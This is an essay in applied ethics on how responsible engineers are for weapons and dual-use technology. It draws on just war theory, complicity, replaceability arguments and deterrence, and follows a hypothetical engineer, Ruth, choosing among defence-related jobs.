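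### Suppliers of guns and food

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer gives less protection to civilians who make what soldiers need to fight than to those who make what soldiers need to live. When military necessity requires it, an army may attack workers in a tank factory, though only at the factory and not in their homes. It may not attack workers in a food-processing plant, because soldiers need food as human beings rather than as soldiers.

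The problem with Walzer's line is that soldiers need food as well as weapons to fight. A firm that delivers meals to the front is helping the offensive, and may help it more than a firm that makes one of several kinds of ammunition. Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, considers workers on both sides of the line, both those who supply weapons and transport and those who supply food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care. She notes that the question has become more pressing as armies have come to rely on private contractors, including in Iraq and Afghanistan.

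Bazargan (2017) reports in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering* that Fabre thinks civilians who contribute to a war are immune from intentional attack, but only because most wars have both just and unjust aims and workers usually can't tell which of them their products will serve. *Causal Contribution in War* also lists Fabre among the philosophers who think that civilians' contributions are usually too small or remote to make them liable. Neither reason in itself distinguishes making guns from making food. *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* disputes the appeal to size, arguing that an act either causes an outcome or doesn't, so no one can escape liability by having caused it only a little.

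Bazargan notes that scientists and engineers who work on weapons are not lawful targets, even if their work substantially helps the war. On the revisionist view, some of them might still be morally liable to be killed, but only if they are contributing to an unjust war, are able to see that it is wrong, and endanger innocent people through their work, and if killing them is necessary to stop that danger. The last condition will seldom hold, because killing a weapon's designer usually saves nobody once the weapon is in use.

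Being blameworthy is different from being liable to attack. On McMahan's account, the gunsmith in Lazar's example might be liable although she has done nothing blameworthy. An engineer who knowingly designed missiles for a war of conquest and has since retired is blameworthy, but nobody may kill her if her death would prevent no harm. The fact that it would be wrong to bomb Ruth's office therefore doesn't show that building the targeting system is innocent. A critic can also tell her that the job is wrong without implying that anyone may attack her for doing it.

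### Fichtelberg's case for engineers

In *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, Fichtelberg (2006) considers arms workers as people with duties rather than as possible targets. He found that the ethics codes of arms companies and engineering societies were of little help to them. Lockheed Martin's code, for example, covered honest business practice but not what customers did with the company's weapons.

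An obvious objection is that engineers are civilians who work far from any battlefield, hold no rank and don't decide when to open fire. Fichtelberg replies that a civilian who picks up a rifle must still distinguish soldiers from noncombatants, so the morality of war doesn't apply only to people in uniform. This correctly answers the objection, but the civilian in the example is firing the rifle. Fichtelberg still has to show that the person who designed it has duties too.

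Another objection is that engineers owe their employers good work, and that anyone who lets private scruples interfere is a bad employee. Fichtelberg answers that a duty to an employer arises only from an agreement and gives way to more serious duties. Most people accept this when they admire whistleblowers. Courts have also refused to let soldiers excuse war crimes by saying they were following orders, and it would be odd if a manager's instructions had more authority than a general's.

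He also doesn't think patriotism settles the matter. Arms firms contribute to national defence, but they also sell abroad and mainly pursue profit. He mentions the Crusader howitzer and the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which industry lobbyists fought to keep although many experts thought the country didn't need them. Ruth's belief in national defence gives her a reason to build what defence needs, which may not be what a particular firm sells.

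The positive part of his case is what he calls "second order responsibility". Criminal law holds people responsible for a crime someone else commits if they gave that person material support, joined in the plan, or knowingly took part in the events that led to it. Engineers stand in a similar relation to the people who fire their weapons. An engineer's responsibility is different from a soldier's, and may be smaller, but it can still be serious.

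#### Choosing an employer

Fichtelberg sees a difficulty in applying jus ad bellum to engineers. On the traditional view, which he cites from Rousseau, ordinary soldiers aren't responsible for their leaders' decision to go to war. Engineers are even further from that decision, so it seems strange to hold them responsible for it.

He turns to the 1961 farewell address in which President Eisenhower warned of a "military-industrial complex". A permanent arms industry profits from war and may push a government towards it, and large stockpiles may make leaders feel invincible. No single engineer has much influence on this, but each chooses where to work. Someone who designs machines for a cigarette factory, knowing what tobacco does, accepts some responsibility for the results. So does someone who sells guns to a street gang, even though the gang picks the victims.

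Engineers should therefore ask whether a company's work makes war more likely and whether it sells to aggressive governments. Fichtelberg thinks this makes them responsible for just cause only "in a very weak sense", and he offers no procedure for answering these questions. He warns that even purely defensive technology can make war more likely, because a government that feels safe behind its defences may be more willing to attack. Before accepting the missile-defence job, Ruth should weigh this risk against the lives that interceptors save.

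Fichtelberg's most extreme example is Gustav Krupp, who ran a huge German arms firm. At Nuremberg in 1945, the Allies indicted him alongside leading Nazis for joining a common plan to wage aggressive war, although he was a civilian. He was too senile to stand trial. Fichtelberg takes the case to show that civilian status was irrelevant to Krupp's responsibility. The indictment shows that the prosecutors thought so, but no court ruled on his guilt. When an American tribunal later tried his son Alfried and other managers of the firm, it dismissed the charges about aggressive war and convicted most of the defendants of plunder or using forced labour. Krupp also had far more influence than an engineer who designed his firm's gun mounts.

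#### Choosing what to build

Engineers have stronger duties under jus in bello than under jus ad bellum, because they have more control over what they design than over which wars their governments fight. Fichtelberg places weapons on a scale.

- Inherently immoral weapons are at one end. No one can use them without breaking the rules of war, because they are cruel, indiscriminate or treacherous by nature. His examples are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and camouflage that disguises soldiers as children or old people. Engineers must not build any of these.
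- Morally mixed weapons have a few legitimate uses and many wrongful ones. Soldiers used flamethrowers against fortified positions in the Second World War, and landmines may endanger no civilians in the closed zone between North and South Korea. Elsewhere, mines go on killing civilians for decades. Engineers have to ask whether wrongful use is common enough to make them responsible.
- Defensive weapons are at the other end. Fichtelberg also permits research into countermeasures, such as protection against an enemy's biological weapons, though he notes that someone might later turn it to offensive ends.

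He extends these duties to supporting equipment. A person who loads a gun knowing that someone else will use it to murder is not innocent, and neither is an engineer who designs a missile to carry nerve gas. Designing a product with both peaceful and military uses is wrong if the designers know that its use will be specifically or primarily wrongful.

### An ordinary weapon in the wrong hands

Rifles, tanks and fighter aircraft don't fit anywhere on this scale. They are hardly defensive by nature, but they have many legitimate uses. Fichtelberg writes that an engineer who designs "a perfectly normal weapon of war" isn't responsible if somebody turns it against civilians. He gives no reason for this claim, though most people would agree with it.

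It can't be enough to remove responsibility that the weapon has legitimate uses, or that someone else freely chooses to misuse it. Both are true of the guns sold to the street gang, and Fichtelberg holds that seller partly responsible. The important difference seems to be that the seller knows who is buying. Fichtelberg himself quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who observe that we blame people for neglecting ordinary precautions even when someone else deliberately exploits the neglect to cause harm.

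A better principle is that engineers are answerable for misuse that they could foresee and could have avoided assisting. A rifle's designer has done nothing wrong if thieves steal one and shoot a family. But if she keeps improving the rifle for an army that she knows has been shooting prisoners for a year, she shares responsibility for the next shooting. The reports of air strikes may be wrong, but because of them Ruth can't treat civilian deaths as an unforeseeable misuse of the targeting system, and she ought to ask the firm about the reports.

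The same principle undermines Fichtelberg's contrast between weak duties about going to war and strong duties about how to fight. An engineer can tell from the design of a nerve-gas shell that using it would be wrong, but she usually can't foresee whether her government's next war will be just. If the war has already begun and her product is for use in it, however, she can investigate whether that particular war is just, so her duty is stronger.

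### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

Fichtelberg condemns nuclear weapons because nobody can confine their effects to soldiers. He relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, which described the weapons' power as impossible to contain "in either space or time". But the judges concluded that they could not determine whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A small warhead used against a warship in the middle of an ocean might also kill no civilians. The case against using nuclear weapons to destroy cities is much clearer.

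It might be right to build a nuclear weapon as a deterrent even if it would always be wrong to fire it. Fichtelberg considers this only briefly. He concedes that the engineer may not be blameworthy if the weapon remains unused, but says that whether it is used is beyond her control and that engineers make weapons to be used. A defender of deterrence would deny this last claim, because a missile that stays in its silo for forty years and prevents an invasion has done what its designers wanted.

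The argument then depends on whether one may threaten to do something wrong. In *Individual Liability in War*, McMahan (2012) discusses an officer who threatens to shoot a soldier unless the soldier obeys an order that will save innocent people. McMahan thinks the threat could be permissible in principle even if shooting the soldier would be wrong. Its permissibility depends on how bad disobedience would be, how likely the threat is to work, how likely the officer is to carry it out, and whether a less dangerous threat would work. Nuclear threats are harder to justify, because the soldier can escape danger by doing his duty, while the inhabitants of a threatened city may have no control over their government.

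Suppose a country without nuclear weapons faces a 10 per cent chance of an invasion that would kill 1 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. If nuclear weapons reduced the chance of war to 1 per cent, but that war would kill 20 million, expected deaths would rise to 200,000. If they reduced the chance to 0.1 per cent, expected deaths would fall to 20,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but building a deterrent could increase or reduce the expected number of deaths depending on how reliably it prevents war.

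So Fichtelberg's verdict doesn't follow from the wrongness of using the weapons. He would also have to show that the risk is too high, or that it is wrong even to intend a massacre conditionally, a claim McMahan calls highly controversial. But Fichtelberg is right that control matters. An engineer who builds a deterrent leaves future leaders to decide whether to use it, so she has to consider how likely they are to do so, as well as what she hopes it will prevent.

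### What each school implies for Ruth

On the traditional view, Ruth may build lawful weapons for a war she doubts, because the rules about going to war bind the people who make that decision, and she isn't one of them. She must still refuse to make banned weapons or a system that can't distinguish a barracks from a clinic. If the air force is using the targeting system to attack civilians, a traditionalist can object to her help as strongly as a revisionist can.

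But the traditional permission fits engineers less well than soldiers. Part of Walzer's case is that soldiers fight because they think they have to, often under threat of punishment. Ruth has three job offers, and nobody will imprison her for declining one. To give her the same permission as a soldier, a traditionalist has to rely mainly on the claim that only leaders are responsible for the war itself. McMahan argues against that claim, and the argument from proportionality seems to refute it.

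On the revisionist view, Ruth may not build the targeting system for a war whose real aim is to take territory. This holds even if the system hits only soldiers, because soldiers defending their country against a wrongful attack keep their right not to be killed. Greater accuracy would spare some civilians and make the conduct of the war less wrong, but it could also help her country win a war it ought to lose. If the war is just, she may take the job, provided the air force fights within the rules.

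The missile-defence job is easier to justify on either view, at least while the interceptors protect cities. The cloud service passes Fichtelberg's test for products with several uses, because it is not specifically or primarily for wrongful purposes. But that test is too lenient for a product with so many customers. Hospitals and banks could account for nearly all the service's use while the armed forces still depended on it to choose targets.

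## How much responsibility a small or replaceable contribution carries

Suppose the war is unjust and Ruth can foresee what the targeting system will do in it. She could still say that she would be only one of a hundred engineers, and that the firm would hire someone else if she turned the job down. Both statements may well be true, but philosophers disagree about how much they excuse her.

### What makes a contribution serious

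Fichtelberg's second order responsibility makes engineers partly responsible for what others do with their weapons, but it doesn't determine how responsible they are. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a way to grade this responsibility. They define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, so the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are robbers too, although neither goes near the vault. Someone who pardons a crime long afterwards is less than complicit, because the pardon didn't help cause the crime.

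The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes a researcher who develops a better face-recognition algorithm as contributing to the harm that others later do with it. It counts as joint wrongdoers the consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. An engineer who spends her week with air force officers, adjusting the targeting system to the current campaign, looks more like the consultants.

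For people who are merely complicit, blame depends on four things:

- Badness: how bad the wrong itself is.
- Responsibility: whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the deed was wrong.
- Contribution: how much her act helped, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether she could undo it, and what part she had in the planning.
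- Shared purpose: how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants.

The essay turns these into a formula, in which CB is blame for complicity and the other letters stand for the responsibility, badness, contribution and shared-purpose factors:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

Someone with no responsibility (RF) for their contribution carries no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not blameworthy. There can still be blame without a shared purpose (SP). A donor who foresees that the recipients will use his money to buy weapons and kill people is complicit even if he wishes they wouldn't. Because the formula multiplies contribution by badness, a tiny part in a terrible wrong can matter as much as a large part in a minor one. With full responsibility and no shared purpose, a contribution of 0.01 to a wrong of badness 1,000 scores 10, and so does a contribution of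 0.5 to a wrong of badness 20. Nobody can measure these quantities. Oddly, the formula's last term also leaves out badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the figure for SP already allows for the difference.

The badness in question is that of the deed, which can differ from how much the person who does it is to blame. Lepora and Goodin discuss a man who kills a woman because someone has threatened to kill his wife. He does the worse thing, but the person who made the threat is more to blame. In the same way, a pilot who honestly trusts his government may have a good excuse for bombing people in an unjust war, but that excuse doesn't apply to an engineer who knows better.

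Several free choices lie between Ruth's code and an explosion. An analyst has to accept the system's proposal, a commander has to approve the strike, and a pilot has to carry it out. Each choice plausibly reduces her share of the responsibility, since each of these people could have stopped the attack, but that depends on how much they really decide. If analysts accept nearly every proposal without checking it, the system's designers bear more responsibility for the strike than the number of people involved suggests.

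### Taking part when it changes nothing

Most people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, explains why he finds these assumptions troubling. A group can do terrible harm even when no single member made a difference to it or controlled whether it happened. Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. On these assumptions, no ordinary crew member was accountable for the fire.

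In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. A navigator who guides his plane to a city in a bombing raid intends to do his part, and that connects him to the whole raid, however much or little difference his plane made. He isn't as blameworthy as someone who burned a city alone. For Kutz, taking part only establishes that a person is accountable, and the proper response depends on his relationship to the victims and to everyone else involved.

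We can reject Kutz's theory without excusing the airmen, because someone can help cause a harm without making a difference to whether it happens. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) imagines two men shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each man can say that Parfit would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Lepora and Goodin also require causation, but they include contributions that might have mattered, such as a back-up assassin's, even if the first assassin doesn't miss.

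Both theories would hold Ruth accountable at the targeting firm, because she would be joining the project and helping to cause the strikes. They differ more about the cloud firm. An engineer there who speeds up a database for every customer helps to cause whatever the air force does with it, but she may never think of herself as taking part in a war. Kutz discusses people who fail or refuse to see where their work leads, and they are harder to account for with a theory about intentions than with one about causes.

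### George's job and the bean thieves

Bernard Williams's part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) contains the best-known example of a replaceable engineer or scientist. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist points out that if George refuses, the research will continue anyway, and the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably push it along faster. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, will say that George should obviously accept, but Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

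Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, has more sympathy with the older chemist. He holds that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, even indirectly, but he thinks people are too quick to believe this of their own acts. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes his example of a hundred bandits who raid a hundred villagers, each of whom has 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one plate, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch's worth, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

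The principle deals with Ruth's point that she would be one of a hundred, but not with her point that she is replaceable. When one bandit stays at home, the beans he would have taken stay on the plates, whereas the firm would advertise Ruth's job if she stayed away.

Governments make the same excuse. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters, and the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said they could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen argues that before relying on this excuse, a seller would need to know how much the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can deliver it then, whether their governments might refuse a licence, and what they charge. If Britain sells more cheaply, its sale makes a difference even though others would have sold, because the buyer can spend the savings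 on more weapons.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours retracts an argument it had sometimes used to defend potentially harmful jobs, that someone else would do them anyway. It cautions that the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large.

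### What Ruth's refusal would change

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), MacAskill imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week. The same subtraction works for harmful jobs, but it should include the time the job would be empty.

Suppose the targeting firm has posts for 100 engineers, who each do one unit of work a month. In a year the full team does 1,200 units, 12 of them Ruth's. If she refuses, her post is empty for two months, and then the firm hires someone nine-tenths as productive, who does 0.9 × 10 = 9 units in the rest of the year. Her refusal reduces the team's output by 3 units, which is a quarter of what she would have done and 0.25 per cent of the full team's annual work.

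If Ruth refuses, the work lost over T months is 2 + 0.1 × (T − 2) units, for T of at least two. Over five years, that is 7.8 of the 60 units she would have done, or 13 per cent. The proportion falls towards a tenth over time because the delay matters less.

Suppose that strikes relying on the system wrongfully kill 400 people in the first year, and that the number of deaths is proportional to the amount of engineering work. Then Ruth's refusal prevents one death, an equal share of the harm would be four deaths per engineer, and the project she would be joining causes all 400.

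Real software doesn't work so smoothly. Three missing units might do nothing, or they might delay a crucial release. But if there is a 1 in 400 chance that Ruth's refusal delays the whole system by a year, the expected saving is still one life. If she knows that the project is months ahead of schedule, the true figure may be close to zero.

The result also depends on who replaces her. George's rival was more zealous than he was. If Ruth's replacement were 1.2 times as productive as she is, he would do 12 units in ten months, so her refusal would change nothing in the first year and would help the project after that. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that each replacement leaves another job to fill, so refusing one post sets off a chain of moves. If the missile-defence firm loses an engineer to the targeting firm because Ruth said no, that loss is one effect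 of her refusal, unless she takes his old job. Refusal would have much more effect if almost nobody could replace the engineer, which may be true of a few scarce researchers.

All this assumes that more work leads to more wrongful deaths. If Ruth's job would be to stop the system from marking clinics as barracks, having a slower engineer do it instead could lead to more wrongful deaths.

### Different conclusions from the same figures

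A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will care about the one death that refusal prevents. Parfit claimed in an earlier book that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together, but he later decided that each person need only consider the expected effects of her own act. An expected death is a serious reason for Ruth to refuse, but other effects could outweigh it. A consequentialist might tell her to take the job if she would give away enough of her salary to save five people, or if the more productive engineer would otherwise take it.

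MacAskill defends something like this for careers he considers morally controversial, including the arms industry, though he accepts that the benefit may have to be much greater than the harm. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than his replacement would have, so an engineer who takes the targeting job and does it well isn't following his example.

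Glover would add indirect effects. He writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also describes spirals, in which a small loss leads to larger ones, as when a political party looks beaten and its remaining voters abandon it. Refusals could spiral too. If several engineers turned the firm down and each post then took six months to fill, each refusal would remove 6.6 units in the first year instead of 3.

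For a participation theorist, Ruth is accountable because she would be doing her part in a project that wrongfully kills 400 people. This holds whether or not refusing would save any of them, and even if her replacement would be more productive than she is. The view seems right about whether Ruth is accountable, but it doesn't explain enough about how accountable she is. A cleaner at the firm may also intend to do her part, and hardly anyone would hold her as responsible as the chief designer. Lepora and Goodin's contribution factor is useful for judging these differences in degree.

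Williams wouldn't settle the question with any of these numbers. He objects to negative responsibility, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. If George accepts this idea, what he must do with his own life depends on what a zealous rival plans to do, and he has to set aside convictions he has built that life around. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. His objection isn't only that George would feel guilty, since a utilitarian who thought taking the job was right would have to regard that guilt as irrational and could give it little weight.

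MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but doubts that many people are in his position, because some have no deep commitment against the work and others misunderstand their own commitments. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, which MacAskill sees as acting with integrity. If George's deepest wish is that there should be less chemical warfare, perhaps he should take the job and work slowly. This argument fails if he is instead committed to not making such weapons himself.

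Ruth doesn't object to targeting systems in general. But if refusing to help kill innocent people is one of her deepest convictions, Williams's argument supports her refusal to work on this one for this war. It doesn't show that every engineer must refuse, because some don't have that conviction. Integrity also doesn't always outweigh other considerations. In another of Williams's examples, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it.

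Christensen discusses Victor Tadros's variation on the case, in which the captain means to kill only one villager and will give Jim some jellybeans if Jim does it for him. The villager will die anyway, but it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. So an act can't be permissible just because someone else would otherwise do it. The original case is different because nineteen people live if Jim agrees. Ruth's salary is a personal benefit, more like the jellybeans, although she wouldn't be killing anyone herself.

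If the war is unjust, being replaceable reduces the good that Ruth's refusal would do, but it doesn't permit her to take the targeting job. For that, she would need evidence that her presence would leave the victims better off. Christensen separates exporters who sell only when they expect to make no difference from those who would sell regardless. Ruth can test herself in the same way by asking whether she would leave if she learned that the firm couldn't fill her post.

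### When the maker cannot see most uses

Makers of general-purpose technology, unlike makers of missiles, can say that they don't know what their customers are doing. Lepora and Goodin's test is whether they could and should have known. Nobody is at fault for missing what no inquiry would have revealed. If inquiry would have revealed a fact, fault depends on whether it was worth the time and effort to find out, and the possibility of helping to kill people wrongfully justifies a good deal of effort.

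The targeting module has one main purpose and the air force uses it every day, so its makers can hardly claim not to know how it is used. It also comes just before people decide whom to attack. A logistics tool that schedules deliveries of fuel and spare parts comes earlier. Its makers know it supports the war, because they know their customer is fighting one, but it also keeps the air defences working, and people must make many more decisions before a delivery contributes to anyone's death.

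A general AI model is usually lower on the scale. An engineer who makes it better at summarising documents doesn't know which summaries matter to the war, and most of them are probably about something else. This is only a partial defence. If the service answers 50 million requests a day and one in 10,000 helps to choose a target, 5,000 requests a day contribute to targeting. Her company also knows much more than she does, since it negotiated the contract and can see which features the armed forces ask for.

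Each product can move up or down:

| Product | Higher responsibility | Lower responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting module | Engineers tune it for the current campaign, or keep improving it after credible reports of wrongful strikes | The firm supplies it only with maps of the country's own territory, for use against an invader |
| Logistics tool | The air force orders a feature to speed bombs to the bases it is using in the war, or has no other workable system | The contract covers only air-defence units, or the forces could easily switch to another product |
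| General model | The company trains a special version on surveillance images, or installs a copy it can neither monitor nor withdraw | The contract excludes choosing targets, and the company can check for this and cut off the service |

Contract terms lower responsibility only if they change what happens. A ban on using a product to choose targets does little if nobody can tell when the customer breaks it. Terms that allow any lawful use are worse, because the company has agreed in advance to uses it hasn't considered. Britain sometimes issues open export licences without limiting the quantity sold or recording its value. In 2015 it issued one for tear gas and other riot-control equipment for Hong Kong. Christensen argues that a government which doesn't know how much it has allowed firms to sell can't plausibly claim to know that the sales make no difference. Similarly, a company that gives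 up its right to check how its product is used can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

How the customer pays can also matter. Christensen notes that many arms exporters only want the money, so their plans would succeed even if rebels destroyed the weapons on delivery. These exporters foresee the harm but don't share the customer's purpose. If the air force paid the targeting firm for each target it struck, the firm's plans would depend on the strikes.

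If Ruth joined the cloud firm to work on features that every customer uses, her contribution to any particular strike would be slight and hard to foresee. She would also be helping hospitals, which might justify the job. Lepora and Goodin would still want her to count her contribution to the war as a real moral reason against the job, as they do when an aid agency has to supply a warlord to feed starving people. If her manager moved her to a team that was adapting the model to read the air force's surveillance images, she would have to reconsider, even though her employer and the product's name hadn't changed.

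## Supporting a country's defence without endorsing its wars

If Ruth took any of the three jobs, she could tell her friends that she supported her country's defence but not its war. Many people who work for armed forces would say the same. Whether her claim would be true depends on what she supports, and on whether supporting something means approving of it or contributing to it.

### Four objects of support

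People who say they support their country's defence may have any of these in mind:

- The right to defend: the country may use necessary and proportionate force against a wrongful attack.
- The institution: the country should have permanent armed forces, with bases, a budget and a chain of command.
- A capability: those forces should be able to do a certain thing, such as track a missile or refuel an aircraft in flight.
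- A particular war: the forces should be fighting this enemy, now, for these reasons.

Supporting a country's right to defend itself doesn't commit anyone to supporting an army, every weapon that army might have, or every war it fights. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 but kept its right to resist an invasion. Someone who wants her country to have an army needn't want it to have nerve gas, and someone who wants the air force to be able to refuel its planes in flight needn't approve of every war in which it does so.

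Opposing a war doesn't imply opposing the army that fights it. Many British people opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 without wanting to disband the British army. A person may also want a capability while distrusting the institution that would control it, for example if her country badly needs air defences but its generals have twice seized power. Even a just war doesn't justify every capability used in it, as Walzer's example of the British bombing of German cities shows.

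A nation has a right to defend itself, but that right covers only force that meets certain conditions. The most common mistake is to infer from the right alone that a particular war is justified. For example, a minister may cite the right and treat anyone who opposes the war as if they had denied it, when the minister still has to show that the war meets the conditions.

So Ruth's opinions are consistent. But her work also supports whatever it helps bring about, whether or not she approves, and in that sense the four are much harder to separate.

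### One capability with two uses

Suppose an air force buys tanker aircraft so that its fighters can patrol the border for longer. The same tankers let its bombers reach a foreign capital 2,000 kilometres away. An engineer who designs a better fuel pump for the tankers improves both the patrols and the bombing, whatever she thinks of the bombing. The same is true of engineers who work on radios, trucks, satellites and AI models. On this objection, work that strengthens a country's defence also strengthens its attacks, so "I support defence, not the war" describes only the engineer's feelings.

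One reply is that some capabilities are mostly defensive. An interceptor that can only hit incoming missiles cannot bomb anyone, but it can still help an attacker. Suppose a rival has 1,000 nuclear missiles and a missile shield can stop 50. The shield is almost useless against a full attack, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 950 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 50. The rival can work this out too, so it has a reason to build more missiles or to fire them early.

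This worry was central to the debate about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence research programme that President Reagan launched in the 1980s and critics called "Star Wars". Reagan said it could make nuclear weapons obsolete. Hiatt and Atkinson reported in the *Washington Post* at the time that scientists at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought it might instead force the United States to develop a more powerful arsenal to get past Soviet defences. Several thousand academics and graduate students signed a pledge, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, not to take part in a programme they called "ill-conceived and dangerous".

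So we also have to ask what an interceptor would add if its owner attacked first. Short-range interceptors around a city would add much less to an attack than a shield against a rival's whole nuclear arsenal, though they may still make a government bolder, as Fichtelberg worries. The reply works for some of what Ruth's missile-defence firm might build, but not for the tankers or the cloud service.

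Another reply is that support can be conditional. The product may be limited, as when a targeting system comes only with maps of home territory, or the engineer may decide to leave if the forces use her work in an unjust war. Limiting the product answers the objection directly, because it makes the defensive capability different from the offensive one. Leaving only stops her from contributing more. How much that achieves depends on the product, since a rifle will fire for decades after its designer resigns, while software that needs constant updates may soon be much less useful.

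The remaining reply is that the capability will do some wrong but more good. We need some numbers to assess this.

### Weighing the shield against the raid

Suppose Ruth could work on a surveillance network that finds tanks and missile launchers up to 400 kilometres away. Over the next ten years, the chance that the hostile neighbour invades is 5 per cent without the network and 3 per cent with it. An invasion would kill 100,000 innocent people. There is also a 20 per cent chance that Ruth's own government will use the network in an unjust war, where it would cause 4,000 additional innocent deaths. These figures are invented.

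The network saves 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 lives in expectation by helping to deter an invasion. Its wrongful use kills 0.2 × 4,000 = 800 people in expectation. If we simply subtract, building it saves a net 1,200 lives. Ruth would do only a small part of the work, but that reduces both figures by roughly the same proportion.

More generally, let r be the reduction in the risk of invasion, D the deaths an invasion would cause, p the chance of wrongful use and W the deaths that such use would add. Subtraction favours building the network when

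r × D > p × W

With the other figures fixed, expected wrongful deaths equal expected lives saved when the chance of wrongful use is 50 per cent, or when the network reduces the risk of invasion by only 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk of an invasion that precisely. If the unjust war has already begun and the air force is certain to use the network in it, the expected wrongful deaths are 4,000, twice the expected number of lives saved. The reply is therefore much weaker for a country already fighting an unjust war than for one that might fight one some day.

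### Why a rights-based theory doesn't simply subtract

Many philosophers think the calculation is wrong even if the figures are right, because the 800 who die are different people from the 2,000 who live, and saving one person does not make up for killing another. On a rights-based theory, each of the 800 has a claim not to be killed, and a slightly better total is not enough to override it.

Most people agree that the reason not to kill an innocent person is stronger than the reason to save one, but how much stronger is uncertain. McMahan (2024), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, looks for an answer in the case of a runaway trolley, in which a bystander can save five people by diverting the trolley towards one. McMahan suspects that philosophers settled on five because they wanted a case in which killing one person was barely permissible. This is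 weak evidence for any exact ratio, since they might have picked four or six without much thought.

We can add this to the formula by giving each wrongful death a weight, k:

r × D > k × p × W

If k is 5, the 800 wrongful deaths count as 4,000, and the network fails. It passes only if k is below 2.5.

Whatever weights we use, Ruth's case also differs from the trolley case, where the same act saves the five and kills the one. Her government wouldn't be preventing an invasion by fighting an unjust war somewhere else. It could have the network, deter its neighbour and leave everyone else alone. The lives saved by its radar don't excuse a wrongful raid, just as saving five patients doesn't entitle a surgeon to murder a sixth person.

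Unlike the government, however, Ruth wouldn't be killing anyone, only risking helping people who might. A theory that forbade every act that could help a wrongdoer would forbid making kitchen knives. So it seems reasonable to use a lower value of k for her than for the people who order the raid, though still more than 1, because she would be contributing to deaths rather than just failing to prevent them. Nobody has shown what the value should be. In this example, she could defensibly judge her contribution either proportionate or disproportionate, which wouldn't be true if the network were certain to serve an unjust war.

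She should also ask whether the wrongful deaths are avoidable. Suppose a restricted version of the network covers only her own country and the border area. It deters less, so it saves 1,000 lives instead of 2,000, but it leads to only 50 expected wrongful deaths. Subtracting wrongful deaths from lives saved still favours the full network, by 1,200 to 950. But if k is 5, the full network fails and the restricted one passes, with 1,000 lives saved against 250 weighted deaths. A rights-based theory thus gives engineers a strong reason to insist on limits to the product, even if they make it somewhat less useful for defence.

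### Preparing for wars that may never come

The example covered ten years. Armies usually last much longer than that, and so do some weapons.

Ned Dobos (2020), in *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine*, asks whether a state may keep a standing military at all. Most just war theorists ask when it is right to fight, but Dobos points out that some wars could be justified even if it were wrong to maintain an institution for fighting them. Similarly, a man might be entitled to shoot an intruder but still be wrong to keep a loaded gun in a house with small children. A military creates risks even in peacetime. Training people to kill may damage them morally, and officers may overthrow the government. Rival states may feel threatened and arm themselves, leaders with an army available may be tempted to use it, and military values may spread into civilian life.

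An obvious objection to Dobos's argument is that a country can't improvise an army after an invasion has begun. Pilots need years of training, and so would a population that planned to resist without weapons. The risks of keeping an army also vary greatly between countries. A coup is unlikely in Switzerland but a serious danger in a country that has already had two. The argument is therefore most convincing when applied to a state that has no likely attacker and often starts wars.

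Ruth's country has a likely attacker, which is a good reason to have some kind of military, but perhaps not the one it has. A force built around interceptors, border troops and reserves might protect the country nearly as well and be much less useful for invading anyone. If the present war is unjust, it is also evidence that the country faces the temptation Dobos describes.

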